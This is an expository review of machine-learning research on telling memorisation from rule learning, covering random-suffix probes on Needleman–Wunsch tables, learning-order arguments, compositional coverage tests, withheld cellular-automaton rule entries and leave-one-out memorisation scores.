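One of its new experiments counts against the original emphasis on long answers. In it, So and colleagues trained models to write only nine cells of the table: the first row and first column inside the border. Held-out accuracy still rose fastest at an intermediate dataset size, though they ran each size only once.

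These nine cells contain little information. If the first letters of the two strings match, all nine scores are fixed. If they don't, the row and the column each depend only on where their first match comes, which gives each five possibilities, including no match. That makes 1 + 5 × 5 = 26 possible answers. With random letters, an answer carries about 4.1 bits on average, almost the same as a four-bit suffix. If the slowdown came mainly from having to fit large tables, it should have been much weaker here.

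There may be a third cause. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the whole dataset at each update, so that examples were repeated equally often in small and large datasets. On a parity task with 20 inputs, six of which determined the answer, a network needed about 1,500 updates with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576. They attribute this to chance patterns in small samples, which make some layers' weights grow faster and so speed up learning in the others. In transformers, they reduced the difference by changing the starting size or the learning rate of the weights that produce queries and keys.

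That mechanism needs no residual fitting. Changing the attention weights in this way would be a more direct test than varying the models' depth, batch size and weight decay, as So and colleagues did. If that shrank the NW slowdown, much of the slowdown would probably be due to the training settings rather than to memorising.

### Every suffix needs repetitions

We can use the experiment's settings to check how much the probe can show. The calculations below are not in the paper.

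In 50,000 updates of 160 examples each, a model trains on 8 million examples, counting repeats. That is 40,000 repeats of each example in a training set of 200, but only 80 in a set of 100,000. If a model needed 100 repeats of an example to memorise its suffix, it would need 125 updates for the small set and 62,500 for the large one, which is more than the run allows. Suffix memorisation must therefore lag on large datasets, regardless of how the model handles the tables.

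The six-layer model should have room for the suffixes, since a hundred thousand of them contain 400,000 bits, about a twentieth of its lowest capacity estimate. The number of times the model sees each suffix is a more plausible limit. The addition model of Du and colleagues had seen each planted answer about 250 times before it began to produce that answer. The suffix also makes up only about a tenth of the output tokens, so early updates probably contribute more to learning the table than to memorising the suffixes.

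This explains why the models learned the suffix late, but not why they learned the table early. A model that memorised whole examples would have just as few chances to learn each table, and a table contains more information than a suffix. The scores depend only on which letters of one string match which letters of the other. Five-letter strings allow 35,312 patterns of matches, so there are at most that many different tables, and specifying one takes up to about 15 bits. Even a model that already knew which tables were possible would have to store nearly four times as much for a table as for its suffix. If the models trained on large datasets had only memorised whole examples, they should have learned the tables last.

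The result on small datasets is harder to interpret. With 40,000 repetitions, almost any method has time to succeed. Held-out accuracy stayed low, which fits whole-example memorisation, but then the model should have learned the shorter suffix first. Perhaps recognising the example is the slow step, and attaching a few more output tokens takes little extra training. Copying and simple regularities within the table may also have made up for its greater length. The curves aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

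### Guesses count as memory

A model that knows nothing about the suffixes will still guess one in 16 correctly, so A_R starts at about 0.06 if So and colleagues counted only complete suffixes. If they scored each bit separately, it starts at 0.5. They don't state how they scored it, but they report that G follows A_V closely, which suggests that they scored complete suffixes. If they had scored each bit, G would be −0.5 at the beginning of training, when the model gets no tables right, and could not follow A_V closely until table accuracy had passed 50%.

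Even then, lucky guesses inflate A_R. If A_R is 0.2 and the model guesses every suffix it hasn't memorised, the share it has memorised is (0.2 − 1/16) ÷ (15/16), or about 0.15. The model has almost no chance of guessing a table correctly, so subtracting A_R from A_T removes slightly too much. A longer suffix would reduce the problem, since the chance of guessing ten bits correctly is less than one in a thousand, but it would also be harder to memorise.

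The relation A_T ≈ A_R + A_V raises another difficulty. Suppose a model can get a training table right either by the rule, with probability A_V, or by memory, with probability A_R. If the two are independent, some tables will be right for both reasons, and a simple sum counts those twice:

A_T = A_V + A_R − A_V·A_R

When both are 0.2, this gives 0.36 and the sum gives 0.40. Correcting A_R for guesses lowers the 0.36 to about 0.32. For the sum to be exact, the model would have to memorise only tables the rule gets wrong. Residual fitting could produce something like this, because training on a table the model already gets right hardly changes the weights. But the suffixes don't show which tables the model has memorised, because it has to learn a suffix for every example.

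The measurements are not precise enough to distinguish 0.36 from 0.40. The later version of the paper indicates that the accuracies were measured on 80 examples at a time, so the 98% threshold allows one wrong table. At an accuracy of about 0.4, the standard error for 80 examples is 0.05. Averaging over five runs would reduce it to about 0.025, but the errors in A_V and A_R add further uncertainty.

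The two formulas differ more later in training. When A_V and A_R are both 0.5, the sum gives 1.0 and the independence formula gives 0.75, but So and colleagues no longer expect the sum to hold by then.

On large datasets, the match between G and A_V is also little evidence about memory. While the model has memorised hardly any suffixes, A_R is close to zero and G is almost the same as A_T. The match then shows only that accuracy on training tables and accuracy on held-out tables rise together, which a researcher could measure without using suffixes. The most informative runs are those on intermediate datasets, where the model has memorised a substantial share of the suffixes by the time it begins to generalise.

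### Held-out inputs with familiar tables

A held-out input may have the same table as a training input. For example, replacing A with T, C with G and G with C turns AC and AG into TG and TC. Letters that matched before still match, so the table is unchanged. More than 99% of inputs use at least three of the four letters, and renaming the letters turns each of these into 23 other inputs with the same table.

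If the training set is a random sample of N inputs, the chance that it contains at least one of those twins is 1 − (1 − N/1,048,576)²³. Some tables are shared even more widely, because a letter that occurs in only one of the strings can sometimes change on its own. ACC and AGG have the same table as ACT and AGG, for instance. Counting every training input with the same pattern of matches gives higher figures:

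| Training examples | Held-out inputs with a renamed twin in training | Held-out inputs with the same match pattern in training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 93% |

So and colleagues do not report excluding these twins from the held-out set. Suppose a model compared the letters of the two strings and then looked up the complete table for that pattern of matches. With 100,000 training examples, it would get about 93% of the held-out tables right without calculating any scores. That is below the 98% threshold, so this kind of lookup can't explain the strictest results. But it might contribute to the early rise in held-out accuracy, which is where G is supposed to detect the rule.

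A twin helps only if the model treats the two inputs alike, so a model that stores tables by their letters would gain nothing from it. In modular addition, a + b and b + a are a similar pair. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that a network under ordinary training did not give both the same answer, even on its training data, until it began to generalise. An NW model may likewise have to learn that only matches matter, which is already part of the rule, before it can use a twin.

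Removing one sum from each mirrored pair (a + b and b + a) also shrinks the dataset, which may itself lower accuracy. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) did this for addition modulo 53, roughly halving the dataset. Accuracy on new sums then reached at most 0.85, but the network did generalise when trained on a larger share of the remaining sums. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, separated the effect of mirrored pairs from that of dataset size by scoring held-out pairs separately according to whether their mirror was in training, and by running a split without mirrored pairs.

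For NW tables, So and colleagues could likewise score held-out inputs with a familiar match pattern separately from those without one. If accuracy were equal in both groups, it would be unlikely that the model was looking up complete patterns. They could also hold out whole families of inputs, so that no match pattern appeared in both the training and held-out sets.

### Does the suffix disturb the model?

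The model also learns the suffixes, so adding them might change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Liu and colleagues found that networks learned a task faster if they had first trained on a small set of random labels, because this made some layers' weights grow. The effect also appeared in transformers that learned modular addition. An NW model instead learns its suffixes and tables at the same time, so memorising the suffixes could help it learn the rule faster, or slow it down by competing for the same weights.

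The simplest check is to compare how fast models learn the tables with and without a suffix. A further check would give each example a new random suffix every time it appears. The output would be just as long, but there would be no fixed suffix to memorise.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) avoided the disturbance in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training picture a random label in addition to its real one, and trained a small extra layer to predict the random labels without letting those labels update the rest of the network. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, the extra layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of training, with 100,000 possible labels. The network's internal vectors had therefore become specific enough to tell most pictures apart.

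The extra layer did badly early in training, either because the network had not memorised much or because the layer had not been trained for long enough; both explanations could have been true. To test this, Becker and colleagues froze the network at each stage and trained a new extra layer from scratch, with the same amount of training each time. Accuracy was still low at the early stages, so lack of training time was not the reason.

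The suffix probe has no such control, though lack of time is its most obvious confound. One could save an NW model at several stages, train each copy on a new set of suffixes for the same number of passes, and compare how many each copy learns. This would be a closer equivalent than freezing, because Becker and colleagues' method measures whether a network's vectors identify an example, while the NW model has to store the suffix itself.

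### Which accounts survive

On large datasets, the models learned the tables in fewer repetitions than the suffixes, although the tables contain more information. They must have used something for the tables that carried over from one example to another, so they can't have only memorised whole examples. This conclusion holds despite the problems with guesses, twins and the exact relation between G and A_V, because repetition affects table and suffix equally. The faster fitting near the onset of generalisation also supports it.

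We can't tell from the probe what carried over. A partial rule would help with many tables, but so would a lookup that responds to a few letters, or a head that copies a neighbouring score. None of these helps with a random suffix, so each would make G positive, and each could also raise held-out accuracy a little. Small adjustments to the mechanism that implements the rule would be equally hard to recognise, because an adjustment that fixes one table may fix others.

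The number of suffixes the model has memorised also does not show how it fits the remainder. A model might memorise its suffixes as whole examples but fit its last few cells by association, because those cells, unlike the suffixes, still follow from the rule.

### Real tables for the wrong inputs

A better comparison would be between real tables and equally complex answers that no rule links to the input. Shuffling the tables among the training inputs, so that each input gets another input's table, would provide such answers. This removes only the link between the letters and the table. The answers keep the same length, scores and internal regularities, and each appears equally often in training.

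Each half of this idea has precedents. In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), Maltoni and Ferrara trained a small transformer on 12,288 binary additions, which it learned in fewer than 50 passes. When they replaced the sums with random digits, it still got only 87.8% of the training answers right after 1,000 passes. However, random digits also lack any regularity within the answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) kept such regularities by shuffling complete label sequences among inputs, but its purpose was to check classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) had earlier recommended comparing such classifiers' accuracy on a real task with their accuracy on a random task that still has some structure.

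With shuffled tables, held-out accuracy would be close to zero under every account, so the comparison has to use the speed at which models fit each cell in training:

| How the model fits the tables | Prediction for shuffled tables |
|---|---|
| Whole-example memorisation | Fitted about as fast as the real tables |
| Lookup from fragments of the input | Much slower in the top-left cells, with little difference in the bottom-right ones |
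| Copying, or lookup from earlier scores alone | No slower where the earlier scores are enough to give the answer |
| A partial rule that compares letters | Slower wherever the rule applies, including the bottom-right cells |

The top-left and bottom-right cells differ because the letters that determine a cell recur often in the top-left corner and hardly ever in the bottom-right. For the last cell, looking up all ten letters is no easier with the real table than with a shuffled one. So a model that needs far fewer updates for the last cell of real tables than of shuffled ones must be using something else, which could be the rule or a lookup that combines nearby letters with earlier scores.

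Shuffled tables would still be easier for models to memorise than random numbers, because an interior cell can take at most two values given its three neighbours, one if the letters match and one if they differ. A model that had learned this from the shuffled tables would have to memorise at most 25 yes-or-no choices for each example, and about 15 if it also learned which combinations of matches are possible. A second control with a random suffix of 15 bits would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the amount of information alone.

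Shuffling only some of the tables would add a comparison within a single run. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, proved a result that supports this design. They mixed examples with random labels into an ordinary training set. For tasks with two classes, and a learner that makes as few training errors as possible, they showed that with high probability:

error on new data ≤ error on real labels + 1 − 2 × (error on random labels) + a term for sampling error

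A model that gets wrong 2% of the real labels and 48% of the random ones should therefore have an error on new data of at most 6% plus the last term. Guessing would get 50% of the random labels wrong, so this model has memorised hardly any of them. The version of the bound for many classes multiplies memorisation by nearly the number of classes, so even a little memorisation makes it useless when there are tens of thousands of possible answers, as in the NW task.

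The reasoning behind the random-suffix probe still applies to a mixture of real and shuffled tables. Nothing marks an example as shuffled, so a model that stored whole examples would store both kinds at the same rate. With a suffix, the model can identify the random tokens by their position at the end of the output and learn them separately from the table.

If 5% of the tables were shuffled, a model that memorised whole examples would fit the shuffled and real tables at the same time, while a model with a partial rule would fit the real ones first. In the cells its rule covers, the partial-rule model should also first output the true scores for the shuffled inputs. The addition model of Du and colleagues did the same with planted errors, giving the correct digit first.

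## Can the order of learning tell a rule from memory?

Several of the findings so far rest on what a model learned first. The addition model of Du and colleagues gave correct digits earlier in training than planted ones, and on large datasets the Needleman–Wunsch (NW) models fitted their tables before their random suffixes. One might infer from both results that a model that learns the patterned part of its training data before the arbitrary part must have learned the pattern, because storing answers one at a time should take about as long for either part.

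### Patterns before noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) made the best-known version of this inference in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They compared image networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or on pictures of pure noise. They reasoned that every example should be about equally hard for a network that simply memorised. They trained a network on handwritten digits for a single pass, starting from 100 different sets of random weights. Across these runs, it consistently got many of the digits right and many others wrong. Pictures of noise differed in difficulty only as much as chance would produce.

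In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training pictures. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. The early peak shows that what the networks learned first also worked on new pictures, so this evidence includes more than timing. They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, could limit how well a network fitted random labels without lowering the accuracy of networks trained on real ones.

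Random labels don't completely isolate memorisation. When the pictures were real and only the labels were random, some examples were still easier to learn than others, which Arpit and colleagues took as a sign that the networks were using shared patterns. Pattern learning can also come after memorisation, as it does in grokking, so a model that memorises early may still learn the pattern eventually.

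### Classes of verbs before single verbs

*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) applied the inference to a dispute about how children learn language. One view is that children form abstract categories early, and the other is that they first store examples of particular words, called exemplars, and generalise later.

Jian and Manning followed GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, through its training. They used verbs such as "give" and "sell", where "to the" introduces a recipient, and verbs such as "go" and "walk", where it introduces a place. For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word predictions over many sentences. They then measured how far apart these averages were using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions with nothing in common.

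The two classes separated about 50 training steps before the verbs within each class began to differ from one another. For two smaller classes, represented by "speak" and "spray", the two changes happened at the same time. Jian and Manning concluded that abstraction comes first in GPT-2.

As a control, they built a learner that only counted which words occurred near each verb in the same training text. In this learner, individual verbs separated before the verb classes did. They therefore attributed GPT-2's order to the way the model learns rather than to the text.

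### Memorisers that seem to learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner with no abstractions can produce the same order. They simulated 71 verbs in two classes, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some shared with every verb, some shared only with its own class, and the rest more or less its own. Two learners estimated each verb's word probabilities from that verb's data alone, so nothing learned about one verb could affect another.

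The first learner has no noise. Its estimate for a verb moves in a straight line from equal probabilities for all words, U, to the verb's true probabilities, P:

estimate = (1 − α)·U + α·P

Here α rises from near 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. The second learner sees actual words, one at a time. After n words, its estimate for word t is:

(count of t + k) / (n + 1,000·k)

The setting k acts as if the learner had seen every word k times before the real data arrived. The larger k is, the less the learner reacts to the first few words it sees.

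Houghton and Kapatsinski adapted criteria from Jian and Manning to identify when each kind of learning starts. They count class learning as starting when at least 10% of the verbs are significantly closer to their own class than to the other, according to a test that uses only the ranking of the distances. They count learning about individual verbs as starting when the average distance within a class stays above 0.01 for three checks in a row.

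The noiseless learner seemed to learn classes first in 85% of 5,400 runs and individual verbs first in 12%. In the other 3%, neither kind of learning met its criterion. For the second learner, the order depended on k:

| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 13% |

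### Why the criteria produce an order

The class criterion is relative, while the criterion for individual verbs is absolute. In one of the simulated settings, two verbs of the same class share 35 of their 50 preferred words, and two verbs of different classes share only 10. A same-class pair therefore differs on 30 words and a different-class pair on 80. For the noiseless learner, this makes the distance between verbs of different classes larger from the start, even while both distances are tiny, and the ranking test detects this at the first check, when α is 0.001.

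The distance within a class counts only once it reaches a fixed size. If every preferred word is 100 times as likely as any other word, I calculate roughly that the average distance reaches 0.01 only when α is about 0.13. Both kinds of difference grow together throughout, but the criteria date the difference within a class more than a hundred times later than the other.

Noise reverses the order when k is small. With k = 0.001, the imaginary sightings total one, so after one real word the learner gives that word a probability of one half. Two verbs with different first words are then about 0.35 apart, which is 35 times the threshold. This difference is almost unrelated to class, because even two verbs of the same class rarely have the same first word. With k = 1, there are 1,000 imaginary sightings, and the same two verbs are only about 0.0002 apart. Chance differences in the first few words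 are then too small to reach the threshold, and the class pattern usually has time to emerge first.

Jian and Manning's control used this kind of smoothing with k = 0.5, so the order it produced may also have depended on k. Their value can't be compared directly with the one in the table, because half an imaginary sighting per word adds up to 500 sightings in the simulation but about 25,000 if Jian and Manning smoothed over GPT-2's whole vocabulary. They also had far more data. Rerunning their control on the real text with a range of values would settle whether the order depends on k. Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that their verbs are artificial and that they simulated two classes where Jian and Manning had four.

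Houghton and Kapatsinski conclude only that the order of the two onsets can't rule out that GPT-2 is a memoriser. Jian and Manning do not seem to have published a reply. One possible fix is to use a ranking test for both onsets. Their data contain about 50 sentences per verb for the two larger classes, so they could split each verb's sentences into two halves and test whether the halves are closer to each other than to other verbs of the same class. The noiseless learner would pass both tests at the first check, so it would correctly show no order.

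### Does the objection apply to random targets?

This objection applies less to the NW probe because So and colleagues used exact-match accuracy for both the table and the suffix. But the two are not equally hard to get completely right, so a difference in timing can still come from the measure.

The simulated memorisers also can't succeed on anything new. Given a verb with no data, both would assign every word the same probability. Their verb classes appear only when the researchers compare verbs afterwards. Verbs of one class have similar data, so any accurate record of the data will show the resemblance, even if the learner never uses it for prediction. An NW model that gets held-out tables right must have applied something from its training examples to new ones. All of Jian and Manning's verbs appeared in GPT-2's training data, so their main measures don't test whether it can do this.

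Success on held-out inputs doesn't rule out every kind of memory. Arpit and colleagues' standard example of a memorising method is nearest neighbours, which stores all its training examples and labels a new input according to the most similar ones. It can get many new inputs right. Exemplar theories in linguistics also let stored examples influence similar new cases, so Houghton and Kapatsinski's learners are stricter memorisers than those theories describe.

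### When the arbitrary part comes first

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained language models up to 100 times on the same string of 1,024 random letters, so there was no rule to learn. Most models went through two phases. In the first, they learned which letters the string contained and guessed among them, so accuracy rose to chance level and stayed there for a while. In the second, they memorised which letter came where.

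The models thus learned a pattern before the arbitrary part, even though no rule governed the order of the letters. Their early progress came entirely from letter frequencies, the simplest lower-order signal. A task governed by a rule also contains such signals, so rapid early learning on it may come only from them.

The order in which the models memorised the strings depended on the accuracy threshold. Guessing gets half the characters right in a string that uses two letters but only about 4% in one that uses 26, so the two-letter string led at first. The models then memorised the 26-letter string faster and finished it earlier. The two-letter string would therefore come first with a threshold of 40% but second with one near 100%.

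To find out why, Speicher and colleagues kept all 26 letters but made "a" more common in some strings. This lowers the entropy, the average uncertainty about each letter. The models again guessed better on the low-entropy strings and took longer to memorise them, so entropy mattered and not just the number of letters.

Álvarez Lucendo trained a small transformer on 250 Wikipedia passages mixed with 250 random sequences. When the random sequences used only the ten digits, the model memorised the Wikipedia text first, as the usual view predicts. When they used 1,000 or 10,000 different tokens, it memorised the random sequences first.

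Entropy may explain the order in which the model memorised the data. Álvarez Lucendo argues that entropy alone would predict the wrong order, because the Wikipedia text has less entropy per token than the sequences drawn from 10,000 tokens, yet the model memorised it more slowly. But Speicher and colleagues also found that models memorise low-entropy strings more slowly. Random digits carry 3.3 bits per token, and sequences from the two larger vocabularies carry 10 and 13.3. Álvarez Lucendo didn't measure the entropy of the Wikipedia text, but if it is between 3.3 and 10 bits per token, which is plausible, the model memorised the data in order of entropy, from highest to lowest.

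A second experiment better supports his explanation that speed depends on how hard it is to identify a sequence from its context. He gave 2,000 sequences random openings that each carried 240 bits, followed by 50 random tokens for the model to memorise. The openings ranged from 120 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 4 to 24 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 1,024. The model memorised the continuations faster when the opening had fewer, more distinctive tokens. With a vocabulary of 4, about 500 sequences share the same token at any given position in the opening. With 1,024, only about two do, so one or two tokens are enough to identify the sequence. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of length and vocabulary, because the opening had to get shorter as the vocabulary grew.

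If a model fits random sequences before natural text, it may still be learning the patterns in the text. It may fit the random sequences first just because they are easier to tell apart.

### When timing counts as evidence

These results suggest that a fair comparison would need patterned and arbitrary targets with the same entropy, measured without knowledge of the rule, because entropy by itself changes the speed of memorisation. The targets should also have the same length, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of length here. Speicher and colleagues found that longer strings were harder only if the extra letters were independent, so repeating a short random string did not add difficulty.

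It is less clear whether a target's position affects when the model learns it. Speicher and colleagues found almost no relation between a letter's position in a random string and when the model memorised it. But a target that follows a long answer has more cues in its context than one that comes first, so it is safer to put the two targets being compared in the same position.

Both targets should also appear equally often and at the same stage of training. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts inserted chosen sequences into the continued training of Pythia, a family of open language models. The models memorised a sequence word for word only after many repetitions, and models that had already been trained for longer did so more readily. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* explains that inserting sequences lets researchers vary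 how often a sequence appears without changing its content, which ordinary training text doesn't allow.

The random suffix meets the condition on exposure but differs from the table in entropy, length and position. Shuffling some of the tables among the inputs would give a control that matches in all four respects. The researcher should then apply the same criterion to both kinds of target and report the order of learning at several thresholds.

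Even a well-matched comparison needs a separate measure of transfer, which is how well the model does on an example it hasn't trained on. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) build this measure into their definition of memorisation in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by several of Speicher's co-authors. They train a second model on the same data without one string and record the lowest loss it ever reaches on that string. They count the first model as having memorised the string only once its loss falls below that level. For example, if the second model reaches a loss of 0.12, a loss of 0.15 in the first is not evidence of memorisation, though a fixed threshold of 0.2 would count it as memorised.

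In one of their experiments, the choice of measure reversed the order in which strings were memorised. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked three strings of different frequency. With the fixed threshold of 0.2, the model memorised the most frequent string first, after 6 passes, and the others after 10 and 12. With a separate threshold for each string, it memorised the rarest first and the most frequent last. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with the rest of the data, so a model can predict it well without having seen it, and must predict it even better before the string counts as memorised.

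For the NW task, the researcher would have to leave out every input with the same pattern of matches, not just one pair of strings. Otherwise the second model's low loss could come from a table it had stored for another pair with the same pattern but different characters.

Timing adds evidence to a transfer test. Held-out accuracy shows that a model has learned something it can apply to new inputs, but the model may still have memorised its training answers. If it fits those answers while it still fails to fit matched arbitrary targets, memorising whole examples was too slow to explain the fit.

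## Which tests on new or altered inputs separate lookup, copying and an algorithm?

The random-suffix probe and the shuffled-table control both examine how a model fits its training answers. Other tests give a trained model new inputs, or altered versions of inputs it has seen. The usual test measures accuracy on held-out inputs, but a held-out input can be new as a whole and still consist entirely of fragments the model has seen. For example, the image models of Wang and colleagues could produce new images by recombining groups of pixels that they had memorised.

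### New combinations of familiar fragments

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, measured how far a model can get with familiar fragments. Their main task takes three tokens and applies two functions in turn:

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

In the main experiments, each token takes one of 50 values. The researchers chose the outputs of both functions at random, so the two-step structure is the only pattern to learn. Suppose f₁ gives the same result for the pairs (3, 8) and (20, 41). The two pairs then lead to the same answer whatever x₃ is. A learner that has seen them agree when x₃ is 7 can treat them as interchangeable. If it has also seen (3, 8) with x₃ = 15, it can give the same answer for (20, 41) with x₃ = 15. Chang and colleagues call the inputs a learner can reach this way the coverage of its training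 set.

A GPT-2-type transformer trained on 10,000 examples learned test inputs much faster when the substitutions they needed were well supported by evidence. On inputs outside the coverage, its accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50. No learner could have done better there, because a random function's results for unseen pairs can't be predicted. With about 20,000 training examples, the model got nearly all new combinations of seen pairs right. Held-out accuracy can therefore be almost perfect even when a model has only learned which fragments are interchangeable.

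The data needed for this grew roughly as n^2.26, where n is the number of possible tokens. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the number of possible inputs by eight but the data needed by only about five. The exponent barely changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

Substitution works less well if x₂ also enters the second function directly. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are then interchangeable only if they share x₂. Even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations in training, the model needed 36,000 passes through the data to reach 96% on the rest. Its internal vectors still grouped inputs by both intermediate result and x₂, so it had learned a separate version of each result for each x₂ instead of one general version. The Needleman–Wunsch (NW) task has the same structure, because a letter affects a cell both directly and through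 the neighbouring scores. Chang and colleagues found that writing out the intermediate results, as an NW model does, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

One remedy is to keep fragments of the test inputs out of training, as well as the whole inputs. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each number is computed from earlier ones, modulo 127. Every such sequence eventually repeats, and two sequences that start at different points on the same cycle share most of their steps, so a random split would put steps from the test sequences into training. For their basic tasks, they assigned whole cycles to either training or testing wherever possible. When each number depended on the previous two, a model that had only stored which number follows each pair would then fail the test.

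### Withholding an entry of the rule

A stricter test withholds part of the rule. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) does this with two-layer transformers and cellular automata, including Rule 150, in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its three parents are 1. The rule has eight entries, one for each combination of parent values. Gray left every cell with one chosen combination out of the loss, at every time step, so training never directly corrected the model's output for that combination.

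Rule 150 computes XOR (exclusive or), which means that changing any one parent changes the output. This makes similar cases misleading. Suppose the missing combination is 101, for which the correct output is 0:

| Parents that differ from 101 | Combinations | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| One | 001, 100, 111 | 1 |
| Two | 000, 011, 110 | 0 |
| Three | 010 | 1 |

The three nearest combinations all give the wrong answer, and a vote of all seven is wrong by four to three. If a method gives weight w(d) to a combination that differs in d parents, the correct answer's lead is:

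3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3)

This can be positive only if a more distant combination gets more weight than a nearer one. Gray proved similar results for several standard methods that predict from similar examples. Using the vectors a transformer learns for 0 and 1 doesn't help such methods either, because at a fixed position these vectors preserve the pattern of distances.

Training can still correct the missing entry through its consequences. Gray's models predicted four rows in succession, each from their own prediction of the previous row. Suppose that a model wrongly gives 1 for 101, and that the cells on either side of this row are all 0:

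| | Correct | With the wrong output for 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting row | 0010100 | 0010100 |
| First step | 0110110 | 0111110 |
| Second step | 1000001 | 1011101 |

The error in the middle cell of the first step does not increase the loss, because the loss leaves that cell out. In the second step, the error makes the cells on both sides of the middle wrong, and the loss includes those cells. The model could correct them by changing its output for 111 instead, but it would then get other cells wrong. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps determine the missing outputs and that one step gives no information about them.

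The result depended on what the model passed from one step to the next. In soft unrolling, it passes on probabilities, so gradients can flow back through all the steps. In hard unrolling, it first rounds each prediction to 0 or 1, and training has to approximate the gradient of the rounding. Without unrolling, it predicts a single step. Gray compared the three on Rule D, which has five parents and therefore 32 entries, and withheld eight of them:

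| Training | Mean accuracy on withheld entries | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft unrolling | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Hard unrolling | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| No unrolling | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

Always guessing the most common output of the withheld entries would score 62.5%, so models without unrolling learned almost nothing about them. Hard unrolling did somewhat better on Rule 30, another rule with three parents. It succeeded there in 16 of 80 runs, compared with 41 for soft unrolling.

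Rule 150 was harder to learn. With soft unrolling, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing entry within 50 passes through the data, all for just two of the eight entries. When Gray trained models on the other six for 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Accuracy on the missing entry stayed near zero until the model got about 85% of the other cells right, then rose steeply. Before that point, the model probably made too many other errors for the effect of the missing entry to stand out.

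One missing entry has only two possible outputs, so some successes could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the Rule D result, because the chance of guessing all eight outputs correctly is 1 in 256. But Rule D isn't pure XOR, so Gray's proof about similarity doesn't cover it. The evidence against similarity for Rule D is that models without unrolling did no better than a constant guess.

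Gray also checked what two successful Rule 150 models had learned. If L, C and R are the three parents, XOR can be written as:

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR

If a model only added up the separate effects of the parents, a formula fitted to its outputs would need no product terms. Gray fitted a formula with all of these terms to the models' outputs and found large coefficients for the products, between −25.3 and 46.1. This confirms that the models computed XOR, but it doesn't show how, because a formula with this many coefficients can fit any function of three bits.

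The first layer seems to gather the neighbours' values and the second to combine them. After the first layer, a linear probe could read the neighbours' values at each cell's position with about 75% accuracy, but could predict the XOR only 57% of the time. After the second layer, it predicted the XOR 98.4% of the time.

Gray's results show that a transformer can learn part of a rule without seeing the answers for that part, even when copying the most similar cases would give the wrong answer. They don't show that it inferred the missing entry from a general parity rule. Training corrected that entry through later cells, so the model may have ended up with eight separately fitted entries. Gray's proof that one transformer block can compute any rule with three parents uses a separate hidden unit for each combination of parent values. Eight separate entries would still count as a learned algorithm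 by the definition used here, because they cover the whole domain.

The finding may not apply to models trained in other ways. Under teacher forcing, a wrong value never reaches later cells, so an NW model would get no indirect correction of this kind. A researcher could withhold one combination of match and neighbouring scores from such a model's loss and see whether the model still gets it right. However, NW scores change gradually from one combination to the next, so the model could often get the right answer from similar combinations.

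Gray obtained a related result with ordinary next-token training. The model received five numbers and had to work out which two operations linked them, with one of 49 pairs of operations missing from training. It averaged 41.8% on the missing pairs, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity method. But both operations in a missing pair also appeared in other pairs, so the test combined familiar parts in a new way, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

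### Leaving out one example

A researcher can also leave out a single training example and see whether the model still gets it right. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorisation of example i as:

mem(i) = P(correct on i if trained with i) − P(correct on i if trained without i)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. If models trained with an example get it right 95% of the time and models trained without it 10% of the time, the score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so a correct answer depends heavily on having seen the example. If models trained without it are instead right 93% of the time, the score is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, so the rest of the data is almost enough to learn the answer.

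A low score doesn't prove that the model has learned the rule, because fragment lookup also works without the example if other training examples contain the same fragments. The model may even have stored the answer, since the score measures only whether it could have answered correctly without storing it.

A high score is better evidence of memorisation, but memorising an example may also help the network with other inputs. Feldman and Zhang studied image networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture clearly improved accuracy on a particular test picture, usually because the two looked alike. Whole-example memorisation, as defined here, would not have this effect.

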